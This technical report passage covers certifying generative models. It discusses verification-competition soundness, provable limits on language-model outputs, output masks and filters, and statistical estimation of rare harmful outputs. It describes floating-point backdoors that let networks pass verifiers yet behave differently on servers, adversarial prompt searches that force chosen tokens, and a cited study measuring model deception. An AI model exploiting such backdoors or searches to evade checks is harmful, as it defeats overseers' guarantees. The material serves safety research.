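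Deployed generators are further from being verifiable than their parameter counts suggest. StyleGAN2, a face generator that Nvidia published in 2019, has about 30 million parameters, fewer than the largest cGAN network, but it has 512 latent coordinates and users sample from all of them. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, starts from 16,384 random numbers and typically applies a network of about 860 million parameters dozens of times to make one image. A verifier would have to treat those passes as one very deep network, and its bounds would get looser with each pass.

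### How a false certificate arises

A verifier that times out has proved nothing, and the competition awards it no points. But software that records only counterexamples will count a timeout as a pass. You can check for this by shortening the time limit. If the share of certified outputs goes up, the software is counting timeouts as proofs.

A tool can also report a failed search as a proof. SobolBox, one of the competing tools, samples inputs, looks for extreme outputs, and reports "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On the cGAN queries, SobolBox found 10 of the 12 counterexamples, and the organisers marked its answers on the other two as incorrect.

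Counterexamples can be much harder to find than that. SoundnessBench consists of 60 queries, many with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and PyRAT found 7. SuperSimple's search, which follows gradients towards a violation, found none, so treating its failure as evidence of safety would have been wrong for at least 45 queries.

For a generator, planting counterexamples is easy. Pick a latent vector at random, run the generator, and ask the verifier whether any input produces an output within a small tolerance of the result. It may find an input or run out of time, but if it ever answers "unreachable", something is broken. (The tolerance allows for rounding, since the exact network may miss the computed image by a tiny amount.)

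Wrong counterexamples are less dangerous than wrong proofs, because anyone can check them by running the network. Agate, an unfinished tool, collected 955 penalties, and its developer traced its poor result partly to a bug that corrupted the counterexamples it returned. A wrong proof can go unnoticed, because the competition accepts a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had already removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining queries, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the competition's rules provide no way to tell it from a bug. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

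### Rounding in the verifier and on the server

Rounding errors in a verifier's arithmetic can make its proof false. In single precision, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluates to 0, so a verifier could "prove" that a unit whose true output is 1 never reaches 0.5.

Careful verifiers round outward, meaning they round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Here the first addition gives a lower bound of $2^{24}$ and an upper bound of $2^{24}+2$. The final interval, from 0 to 2, is loose but contains the correct value. Many tools don't do this. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used the resulting rounding errors to construct adversarial images for networks that a verifier had approved. They argue that a verifier without sound floating-point arithmetic guarantees nothing if an attacker can choose the inputs or the weights.

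Rounding outward still isn't enough if the server adds in a different order from the verifier. A verifier that subtracts $2^{24}$ before adding the 1 has nothing to round, so its interval contains only the number 1, while a server that adds the 1 first outputs 0. Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack that fooled every verifier they tested. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of additions on the machine running them, and that behave differently there from their mathematical definition.

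Comparing the verified file with the deployed system on many inputs will catch an accidental mistake, such as a wrong weights file or different image scaling. It may well miss a deliberate backdoor of this kind if the test machine isn't configured exactly like the server. Deploying a network that uses whole-number arithmetic is more reliable, because the order of additions then doesn't change the result as long as no sum overflows.

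When the target is an exact output $x$, a verifier may find an input that gives $x$ in real arithmetic, while the server's output differs in the last digit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the query's conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output is off by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Somebody certifying a generator also has to decide whether a near miss counts, and stating a tolerance in the query is cleaner than applying one afterwards.

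### Why proofs about programs have scaled further

Proofs about ordinary software have recently reached a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to try to make it crash.

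According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. They hold for every input under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, far more than the number of points in the latent space of any generator in the competition.

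OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and Claude wrote proofs for Rocq, a program that checks every step. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a binary with 18,000 instructions. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

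The number of inputs matters so little because programmers deliberately write checks that keep these programs safe, and those checks can be used in a proof. For example, a loop might compare its position with the length of a file before it reads each byte. One short argument shows that it never reads past the end, whatever the file contains and however long it is. Nobody wrote a check into a trained generator to stop it from drawing a particular face, so if it can't draw that face, the reason lies in the combined effect of millions of numbers.

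A generator is also a program, so one could prove that it never crashes. But that proof would only show that the multiplication loops read the right places in memory. It would still hold if somebody replaced the trained weights with random ones, so it can't establish anything about which images the generator produces. A proof about images has to use the values of the weights, and a verifier that uses them has to handle the same undecided units as any other verifier.

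An AI model might still find shortcuts that a general verifier misses, such as a relation between pixels that holds for every input. With a trustworthy checker, it would be safe to try the model's suggestions, since a wrong one would only waste time. So far, AI's clearest contribution to this field has been writing verifiers. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second in the competition, settled 3,108 queries and gave no incorrect answers.

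A requirement of no crashes is also unusually easy to state. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing assumptions. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* gives an example. Its author had Claude run 16 fuzzers overnight on a formally verified compression library, and they found a crash in a parser that the proofs didn't cover.

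The treatment of the surrounding code, which has to enforce the input limits that a certificate assumes, does carry over to generators. Claude's proofs are about compiled machine code, which is much closer to what a server runs than a mathematical description of a network is, although a copy compiled for another processor needs its own proof. The same approach could prove that every request passes through the clipping step, that a seed always produces the same noise, and that the server performs its additions in the order the verifier assumed.

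## Certifying what a language model cannot say

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network scores every token in the vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses the scores to choose one. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the rule chooses a special token that ends the output. The generator is therefore the network and the decoding rule together. Its input is the prompt, plus a random seed if the rule needs one. The question is whether any permitted prompt leads to a given string.

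Several token sequences can produce the same text. If the vocabulary contains a, b, c, ab, bc and abc, the model can write "abc" in four ways, and a certificate that covers only the usual one does not rule out the other three. The claim also has to specify whether it rules out the string only as the whole output or anywhere in the output.

### Plain sampling can produce every string

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. A token $t$ with score $s_t$ gets

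$$P(t)=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The softmax gives every token a positive probability after every prompt, because an exponential is never 0. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In exact arithmetic, a model that samples from these probabilities can therefore produce every string from every prompt, so any claim that it can never produce a given string is false. Training can only make a string unlikely. For example, a string of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, comes up on average once in $10^{60}$ attempts.

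A language model cannot produce every string if the operator masks certain tokens or limits the output length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) therefore treat "every string is a possible output" as an assumption that needs justifying for each system in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.

Rounding creates exceptions too. In single precision, $e^{-104}$ rounds to 0, so a token whose score is 104 below the top score gets probability 0. A sampler that uses 24-bit random numbers may also skip tokens with a probability below one in 17 million. A certificate based on these effects would be unreliable, because changing the number format or sampler can remove them.

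### Three tokens and six decoding rules

Many systems don't sample from all the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and samples among them. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

Suppose a model has the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe". It computes a number $x$ from the prompt and gives the tokens the scores $x$, $-x$ and $-0.5$. At $x=0.7$, their probabilities are 64.6%, 15.9% and 19.5%.

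| Decoding rule | Can "maybe" appear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | yes, for every $x$ | its probability is always positive |
| Greedy | never | the larger of $x$ and $-x$ is at least 0 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | yes | it comes second at $x=0.7$ |
| Top-p, $p=0.7$ | yes | at $x=0.7$, "yes" alone falls short of 70% |
| Top-p, $p=0.5$ | never | see below |
| Top-p, $p=0.5$, temperature 2 | yes | at $x=0.7$, "yes" drops to 48.9% |

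With $p=0.5$, only the top token is kept if $|x| \ge 0.5$, because it has at least 57.6% of the probability. If $|x| < 0.5$, "maybe" ranks last, and the other two tokens together have at least 76.7%.

The temperature divides all the scores before the softmax. It doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect which tokens greedy decoding or top-k can choose, but it does affect which ones top-p can choose. An operator using top-p who raises the temperature from 1 to 2 to get livelier text can make a correct certificate false without changing the weights.

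For a longer target, one run of the model is enough to check whether a given prompt can produce it. The checker appends the target to the prompt and looks at the scores at each position. Under greedy decoding, every target token must have the top score at its position. Under top-k or top-p sampling, every target token must be among the tokens kept, and then some sequence of random choices produces the target. Rounding on the server can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, but if it changes each score by at most $\eta$, a token that leads by more than $2\eta$ will keep the top score.

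### Tokens that can never come first

The proof that greedy decoding never picks "maybe" does not depend on how the model computes $x$, so it covers prompts of every length. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched real models for tokens that greedy decoding can never pick.

The last layer of a language model computes the score of token $t$ as $w_t\cdot h+b_t$, where $h$ is a vector that the earlier layers have computed from the text. The token can come first only if some $h$ satisfies

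$$(w_i-w_t)\cdot h+(b_i-b_t)<0\qquad\text{for every other token }i.$$

These are linear inequalities, so a linear program either finds such an $h$ or proves that none exists. Without the constants $b_i$, a token can never come first if its weight vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the others. This is possible because the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of $h$. The translation models in the study typically had about 30,000 tokens and vectors of at most 1,024 numbers.

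The linear program was slow for more than about 1,000 tokens, so Grivas and colleagues first ran a quick search for a suitable $h$ and used the program only on tokens for which the search failed. They tested 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found tokens that could never come first in 13 of the translation models and in none of the language models. Most of these tokens were rare or garbled.

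This kind of certificate takes little compute and covers all prompts, but it rarely applies to text that anyone wants to forbid. The program also limits each coordinate of $h$ to between $-100$ and 100, and a reviewer would have to confirm that the deployed model stays within those limits. Failing to get a certificate doesn't show that a token is reachable, since the earlier layers may never produce the required $h$.

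### Too many prompts to try

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{10}$ prompts of length two and $10^{15}$ of length three. Testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take 116 days for length two and about 32,000 years for length three. Each token carries about 16.6 bits, so a prompt of 31 tokens has roughly as many possible values as a latent vector of 512 bits.

Counting can also show that unreachable strings exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{50}$ prompts of at most ten tokens, and greedy decoding turns each into one output. There are $10^{55}$ strings of eleven tokens, so at most about one in 100,000 is reachable from a prompt that short. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for sampling in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. The argument still works because a single prompt can give at most 100 different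 outputs a probability of 1% or more each.

But nearly all strings of eleven tokens are gibberish, and the count doesn't show which strings are unreachable. It also rules out no strings once prompts can be longer than the output. A longer prompt can contain the target string and ask for it to be repeated, which a model trained to follow instructions will usually do if the text is harmless.

### A formula hidden in a prompt

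Yu and colleagues also proved that, under greedy decoding, it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt makes a given transformer output exactly a given target text. The prompt's length may be at most a given polynomial in the target's length. A proposed prompt is easy to check, so the problem is in NP.

The hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a transformer with one token for each variable and one for each clause. Its single attention layer measures each token's share of the text. A variable counts as true if its token is common in the prompt and false if it is absent or very rare. The target output is the clause tokens in order, and the transformer writes each one only if its clause is true.

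The idea also works for shorter clauses. Take the formula

(x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x2).

A prompt made of copies of the token for x1 satisfies all three clauses, so the model writes the complete list. If the prompt contains equal numbers of both variable tokens, the third clause fails and the model's output differs from the target at that point.

The vocabulary size $V$ is the number of variables plus the number of clauses. So if Stearns and Hunt's conjecture SH holds, no algorithm can decide in $2^{V^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, times a polynomial in the network's size, whether a suitable prompt exists, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. As with the clause networks, this applies to a family of specially built models. Their vocabulary grows with the formula, whereas a deployed model's is fixed.

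### Prompts of unlimited length

Most theoretical work on transformers uses a yes-or-no output instead of a target string. The problem is then to decide whether a network accepts any input, which is called satisfiability or non-emptiness. Deciding whether any prompt makes a given token come first is a problem of the same form.

The difficulty depends heavily on the details of the model. Hardmax attention, a simplification of the usual softmax attention, uses only the positions with the highest attention score. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024), *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) study transformers. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies state space models, an alternative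 to transformers that carries a memory of fixed size from token to token.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking the evidence for a yes answer may take exponential time.

| Network | Prompt length | Numbers | Difficulty | Source |
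|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax attention, detailed position codes | unlimited | exact, or precision that grows with the log of the length | undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax attention, two layers, no position codes | unlimited | exact | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Attention to one position at a time, earlier positions only | unlimited | fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
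| Softmax or hardmax attention, position codes that repeat | unlimited | fixed precision | in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Hardmax attention, detailed position codes | at most $n$ tokens | exact | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| State space model | unlimited | no restriction | undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
| State space model | at most $n$ tokens | no restriction | NP-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

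The undecidability result for softmax attention relies on the fact that a transformer with two attention layers can test any polynomial equation in the numbers of times that different tokens occur. For example, one could build a transformer that accepts a prompt exactly when it contains $x$ copies of a, $y$ copies of b and $z$ copies of c, all at least 1, with $x^3+y^3=z^3$. This transformer accepts no prompt, but certifying this amounts to proving Fermat's last theorem for cubes. Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any prompt.

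This needs prompts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with them. Fixed precision makes the problem decidable, but not easy. Bergsträßer and colleagues' construction starts with a counter. The accepted inputs consist of blocks such as

0000a# 0001b# 0010a# … 1111b#

At each separator #, the network uses attention to find the previous separator and checks that the four-bit number has increased by 1. Counting from 0000 to 1111 takes 16 blocks of six symbols, so the network rejects any input shorter than 96 symbols. With $n$-bit numbers, the count takes $2^n$ blocks, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially in $n$.

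The full construction joins many such sequences as the rows of a table. For each block, attention can find the previous block with the same number, which is the cell directly above, and compare the two. The rows can then record the successive memory states of a computer with $2^n$ memory cells. Such a computer can count to $2^{2^n}$, so for $n=10$ the shortest accepted prompt can have more than $2^{1024}$ tokens.

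EXPSPACE is known to be larger than P, so this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. But it relies on prompts that nobody could type, and it applies to transformers whose attention picks a single position. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe such inputs.

A deployed model has a context window, which limits the length of prompt and output together. This brings the problem back into NP if one measures difficulty in terms of the window's length. (In terms of the number of digits needed to write the length down, it is NEXPTIME-complete for the hardmax networks. A limit of 100,000 tokens takes only six digits to write, but just reading one prompt of that length takes 100,000 steps.)

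Limiting the prompt isn't enough to make certification possible if the output can go on forever. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), softmax transformers of a fixed size can simulate any computer program if their precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. No algorithm can then always decide whether a given token will ever appear, even for a single prompt, because such an algorithm could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. If the output length is limited, one can run the model up to the limit and check whether the token appears.

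### What prompt searches have found

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much of a model's output a short prompt can control. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and chose a target for the next token. A program then searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce the target under greedy decoding. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all small or mid-sized models by today's standards.

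The search succeeded for over 97% of 5,000 passages when the target was the token that actually came next in the article. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. When targets were chosen evenly across the whole ranking, the search succeeded for 46% of them on Falcon-7b, and in some cases four tokens or fewer were enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low probability after one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a token is unreachable.

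The other 54% of those targets remain undecided. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are $2^{160}$ ten-token prompts, and the search tried only a tiny fraction of them.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are unreachable, though only for a single attention layer. Attention outputs a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and a short prompt can contribute only so much to that average. Suppose a passage has nine tokens, all contributing the vector $(0,1)$, and attention weights every token equally. The target output is $(1,0)$, and each prompt token can contribute any vector of length at most 1. The prompt has to cancel the passage's second coordinate, which takes at least nine prompt tokens. The theorem generalises this to unequal weights, and its bound on what the prompt can cancel grows in proportion to the number of prompt tokens. The theorem doesn't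 carry over directly to a whole model, which has many layers and turns the final vector into a choice of token.

More recent work samples ordinary inputs to estimate which outputs they can produce. *GenCtrl* (2026) gives statistical bounds for such estimates and reports that current language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". One experiment in *Controllable AI* (2026) tried to steer the formality of text from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, through corrections over five turns of dialogue. The corrections did not reach most of the range of formality, and the study labels that region "certified not reachable".

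That label means something weaker than "unreachable" does in this report. The certificate comes from sampling, and it concerns a measured property of the text rather than a particular string. If one input sequence in a million produces a given level of formality, a sample of 10,000 random sequences will miss it 99% of the time. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts designed to force a single token. The results here don't contradict theirs, because a model can be hard to steer with normal requests and still produce almost anything when someone searches for the right prompt.

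### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states, the vectors that a transformer computes inside its layers. This seems to offer a shortcut, because if no two prompts share a hidden state, one might hope to work backwards from an output to the only prompt that could have caused it.

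The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and context window, random initial weights, and smooth activation functions such as GELU. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final hidden states is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set of volume zero. Some weights give the two prompts different final hidden states, so the distance isn't 0 everywhere. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the set where it is 0 with probability 1, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

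They also compared every pair of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same final state in any of the models they tested. But at finite precision, some prompts must share a final state if the context window is long enough. A state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has $2^{65536}$ possible values, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows more 4,000-token prompts than that.

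The SIPIT algorithm recovers the prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can try vocabulary tokens for the first position until one produces the given state, then do the same for the second, and so on. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that takes at most two million trials, compared with $10^{100}$ to try every possible prompt. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

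SIPIT could certify that no prompt produces a given list of hidden states, by finding a position where no token gives the required state. But somebody who wants to rule out a sentence doesn't have such a list. The sentence only determines which token must rank highest at each step, and a huge number of hidden states satisfy that. There are $10^{15}$ prompts of three tokens and only $10^5$ possible next tokens, so at least one token must be the greedy choice for at least ten billion of these prompts. Injectivity guarantees that their hidden states differ, but we can't tell from it whether any prompt leads to a state that starts the forbidden sentence.

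Recovering an input from the final position's state alone is also unsolved. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this to future work, and a follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), again starts from the states at every position of a real input.

### Vectors that no token has

The surjectivity theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab shows that a transformer can produce any output if each input position can hold any vector. A prompt can use only the vectors that the model assigns to its tokens, called embeddings, so the theorem does not show that prompts can produce every output.

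Suppose "maybe" in the earlier example has the score 0.3 instead, so greedy decoding picks it whenever $x$ lies strictly between $-0.3$ and 0.3. Suppose also that $x$ is the average of the prompt tokens' embeddings, which are 1 for "yes", $-1$ for "no" and 2 for "maybe". No one-token prompt produces "maybe", because no token's embedding lies in that range, but the prompt "yes no" does, because its average is 0. If "no" had the embedding 0.5, the average could never fall below 0.5, so no prompt of any length could produce "maybe".

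The last argument uses only the interval that contains the tokens' embeddings. A verifier can do the same with a real model by letting each input position range over a box that contains all the embeddings. If it proves that the target token cannot come first for any vectors in the box, no prompt of that length can make it come first. The box must be bounded because, if arbitrary vectors were allowed, the surjectivity theorem would provide an input for every final vector $h$, and the verifier could rule out only tokens that never come first for any $h$.

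The box also contains blends of tokens that nobody can type, so a counterexample found there may not correspond to any prompt. The problem is large as well, since a prompt of 100 tokens, each embedded as 4,096 numbers, has 409,600 inputs, nearly three times as many as the largest VGG-16 query in the 2026 verification competition.

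## Guarantees on the whole system or on a probability

A generator's outputs reach users through code that the operator controls. An operator who can't prove that the network never produces a given output can often use this code to block it. The proof that the output never leaves the system then only has to cover a few lines of code.

### Properties that hold for any weights

If the last step of an image service replaces every pixel value $x$ with $\min(x,\,0.8)$, no image it returns can have a pixel brighter than 0.8. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also covers the input-convex networks for which ruling out bright pixels was NP-hard.

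A token mask works similarly for text. Before the decoding rule chooses a token, the mask removes the forbidden ones from the candidates. (Merely lowering their scores isn't enough, because softmax would still give them a positive probability.) Take the earlier vocabulary of a, b, c, ab, bc and abc, along with a token that ends the output, and suppose the operator wants to keep "abc" out of the text. The mask has to remove every token that would complete the forbidden string, not only abc itself. After "ca" it removes bc as well as abc, and after "cab" it removes c as well. The proof is a short induction:

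1. The empty text doesn't contain "abc".
2. If the text so far doesn't contain "abc", the mask allows only tokens that keep it that way.
3. So the text never contains "abc", whatever the weights, the prompt, the temperature or the seed.

The token that ends the output adds no characters, so the mask never removes it and the model always has at least one allowed token. The proof assumes that nothing changes the text afterwards. If later code strips hyphens, for example, "a-bc" becomes "abc".

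Grammar-constrained decoding extends this idea to a whole format. The mask allows a token only if the resulting text can still be completed to satisfy the grammar. Every finished output therefore follows the grammar, though a length limit can cut an output off before it is finished.

An exact-match filter compares the network's finished output with the target $x$ and returns a fixed blank image if they match. The combined system therefore cannot output $x$, even if the network encodes a hard formula. This takes one comparison per request instead of a search through $2^n$ inputs. The same method works for near matches and any other forbidden set that a program can test.

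| Code | What an honest certificate could say |
|---|---|
| Clamp | "No image that this service returns has a pixel value above 0.8." |
| Token mask | "No text that this service returns contains the string 'abc'." |
| Grammar | "Every response that this service marks as complete is a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD." |
| Exact-match filter | "This service never returns image $x$, pixel for pixel." |

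Each certificate must also identify the version of the code and cover every route by which outputs leave the system. Anyone who has the weights can run the network without the code, so these guarantees give no protection if the weights are public.

A filter excludes the strings on its list, but not other ways of saying the same thing. The masked model can still write "a, b, c" or "the first three letters of the alphabet". In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and their test for one exact sentence missed the same instructions in a different word order. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a single worrying token would be easy to filter out, but the behaviours people worry about probably involve long stretches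 of text or actions in the outside world.

An operator can use a classifier C to filter responses by meaning. This guarantees by construction that the service returns no response that C flags, but it does not cover harmful responses that C misses or limit the rate at which they occur.

### What a million clean samples show

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a system's responses are bad. The chance that $N$ independent samples contain no bad response is $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. This bound falls to 5% at $pN=\ln 20\approx3$. So if a test of $N$ samples finds no bad response, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/N$. The 95% means that if $p$ were higher than that, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no bad response.

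*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts failure rates into expected incidents by multiplying them by the number of requests. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, that gives:

| Clean samples | Bound on the rate | Expected failures a day, at most | Testing time at 1,000 samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 3,000 | 17 minutes |
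| $10^9$ | $3\times10^{-9}$ | 3 | 12 days |

Published tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of a certain kind of deception in 2,800 runs of a model. If those runs were independent, the rate could still be as high as one in 930.

Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that one should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a checker notices only half of the bad responses, the bound on the true rate doubles to $6/N$. The developer also has to count every run of the test. A model with a rate of $3/N$ passes 5% of the time, so a developer who runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

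All of this assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, an assumption that fails when an adversary chooses them. For a generator with 512 latent bits, a failure rate of $3\times10^{-9}$ still allows more than $2^{483}$ bad latent vectors. An attacker who knows one can submit it every time and raise the failure rate to 100%.

If the attacker controls the prompt but the server draws the random seed, repeated tests of that prompt can bound its failure rate. But the attacker can also try repeatedly, and at a failure rate of three in a million, a million attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but gave at least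 one harmful answer to 74% when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change its failure rate by orders of magnitude, so a bound for one wording doesn't apply to another.

An honest certificate could say:

> "We drew one million prompts independently from distribution D and generated one response to each. Checker C flagged none. With 95% confidence, C would flag fewer than three in a million responses to prompts from D. This bound does not cover prompts chosen to cause a failure."

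### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

If the rate is one in a billion, even a billion samples may contain no failure. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing samples $y_i$ from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, in which failures are common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i\,:\,y_i\text{ is a failure}}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

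where $p(y_i)$ is the probability of $y_i$ in the real system. This estimate has the correct average, but that is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Suppose a model has two bad answers, A with probability $10^{-6}$ and B with probability $10^{-4}$. The proposal raises A to 10% and leaves B unchanged. A run of 1,000 samples contains about 100 copies of A, each with weight $10^{-5}$, and in nine runs out of ten it contains no B. The estimate is then $10^{-6}$, about 100 times too low, and nothing in the sample gives this away. If B does turn up, it has weight 1 and makes the estimate about ten times too high.

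Wu and Hilton ran the first systematic comparison of such methods for language models. They fed random token sequences to transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a given token would get the top score. The true probabilities, which they measured with $2^{32}$ samples, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model only $2^{16}$ times, which is too few for most of these tokens to get the top score even once.

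Two of their methods used importance sampling, with the model's gradients guiding the search for inputs that favour the target token. A third method, instead of searching for inputs, collected the vectors that the model computes just before scoring the tokens. It split each vector into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turned $n$ real vectors into $n^2$ artificial ones, and the method counted how many of them put the target token first. Importance sampling was more accurate than the third method, and all of these methods beat ordinary sampling.

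Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out that Wu and Hilton's comparison had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which a certifier wouldn't have. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-a-billion event becomes, say, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. It was less biased than pairing, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. Pairing may be the better choice for a safety certificate because it tends to overestimate, and it performed best when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily.

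Methods that don't search for failures can work where searching is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for its probability. The estimate is good, but it can't certify that an output is unreachable, since it's the same for outputs the function can produce and for any that it can't. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops this approach further and needs no samples, but so far it covers only untrained wide networks with random weights.

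More recent studies mostly fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's own random choices lead to a failure:

| Study | Where the failures come from | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | adding a vector to the model's activations that makes it less safe | rates near $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | reversing the change that safety training made | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three, for rates down to about $10^{-5}$ |
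| Yang and colleagues | training a copy of the model to fail more often | for rates below $10^{-7}$, 95% of runs within a factor of about 16, on average |

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They report that the search method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) never found the events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of building a less safe one, and keep shifting their sampling toward the partial responses that look most likely to end in failure.

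Reichherzer and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, an open model trained to write more secure code. They exaggerated the reversal of that training until failures were common, then measured the failure rate and how fast it was changing. They estimated the real model's failure rate by extending a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back from the exaggerated model. In their main example, 1,024 samples from the exaggerated model contained 124 failures. They also estimated the real model's rate by importance sampling, which reweights the same samples. When the program could fail in several ways and the exaggerated model rarely produced the relevant ones, importance sampling gave one estimate that was 77 times too low and another that was 11 times too high. The straight line was more accurate in those two cases, but its worst estimates were eight times too low and five times too high.

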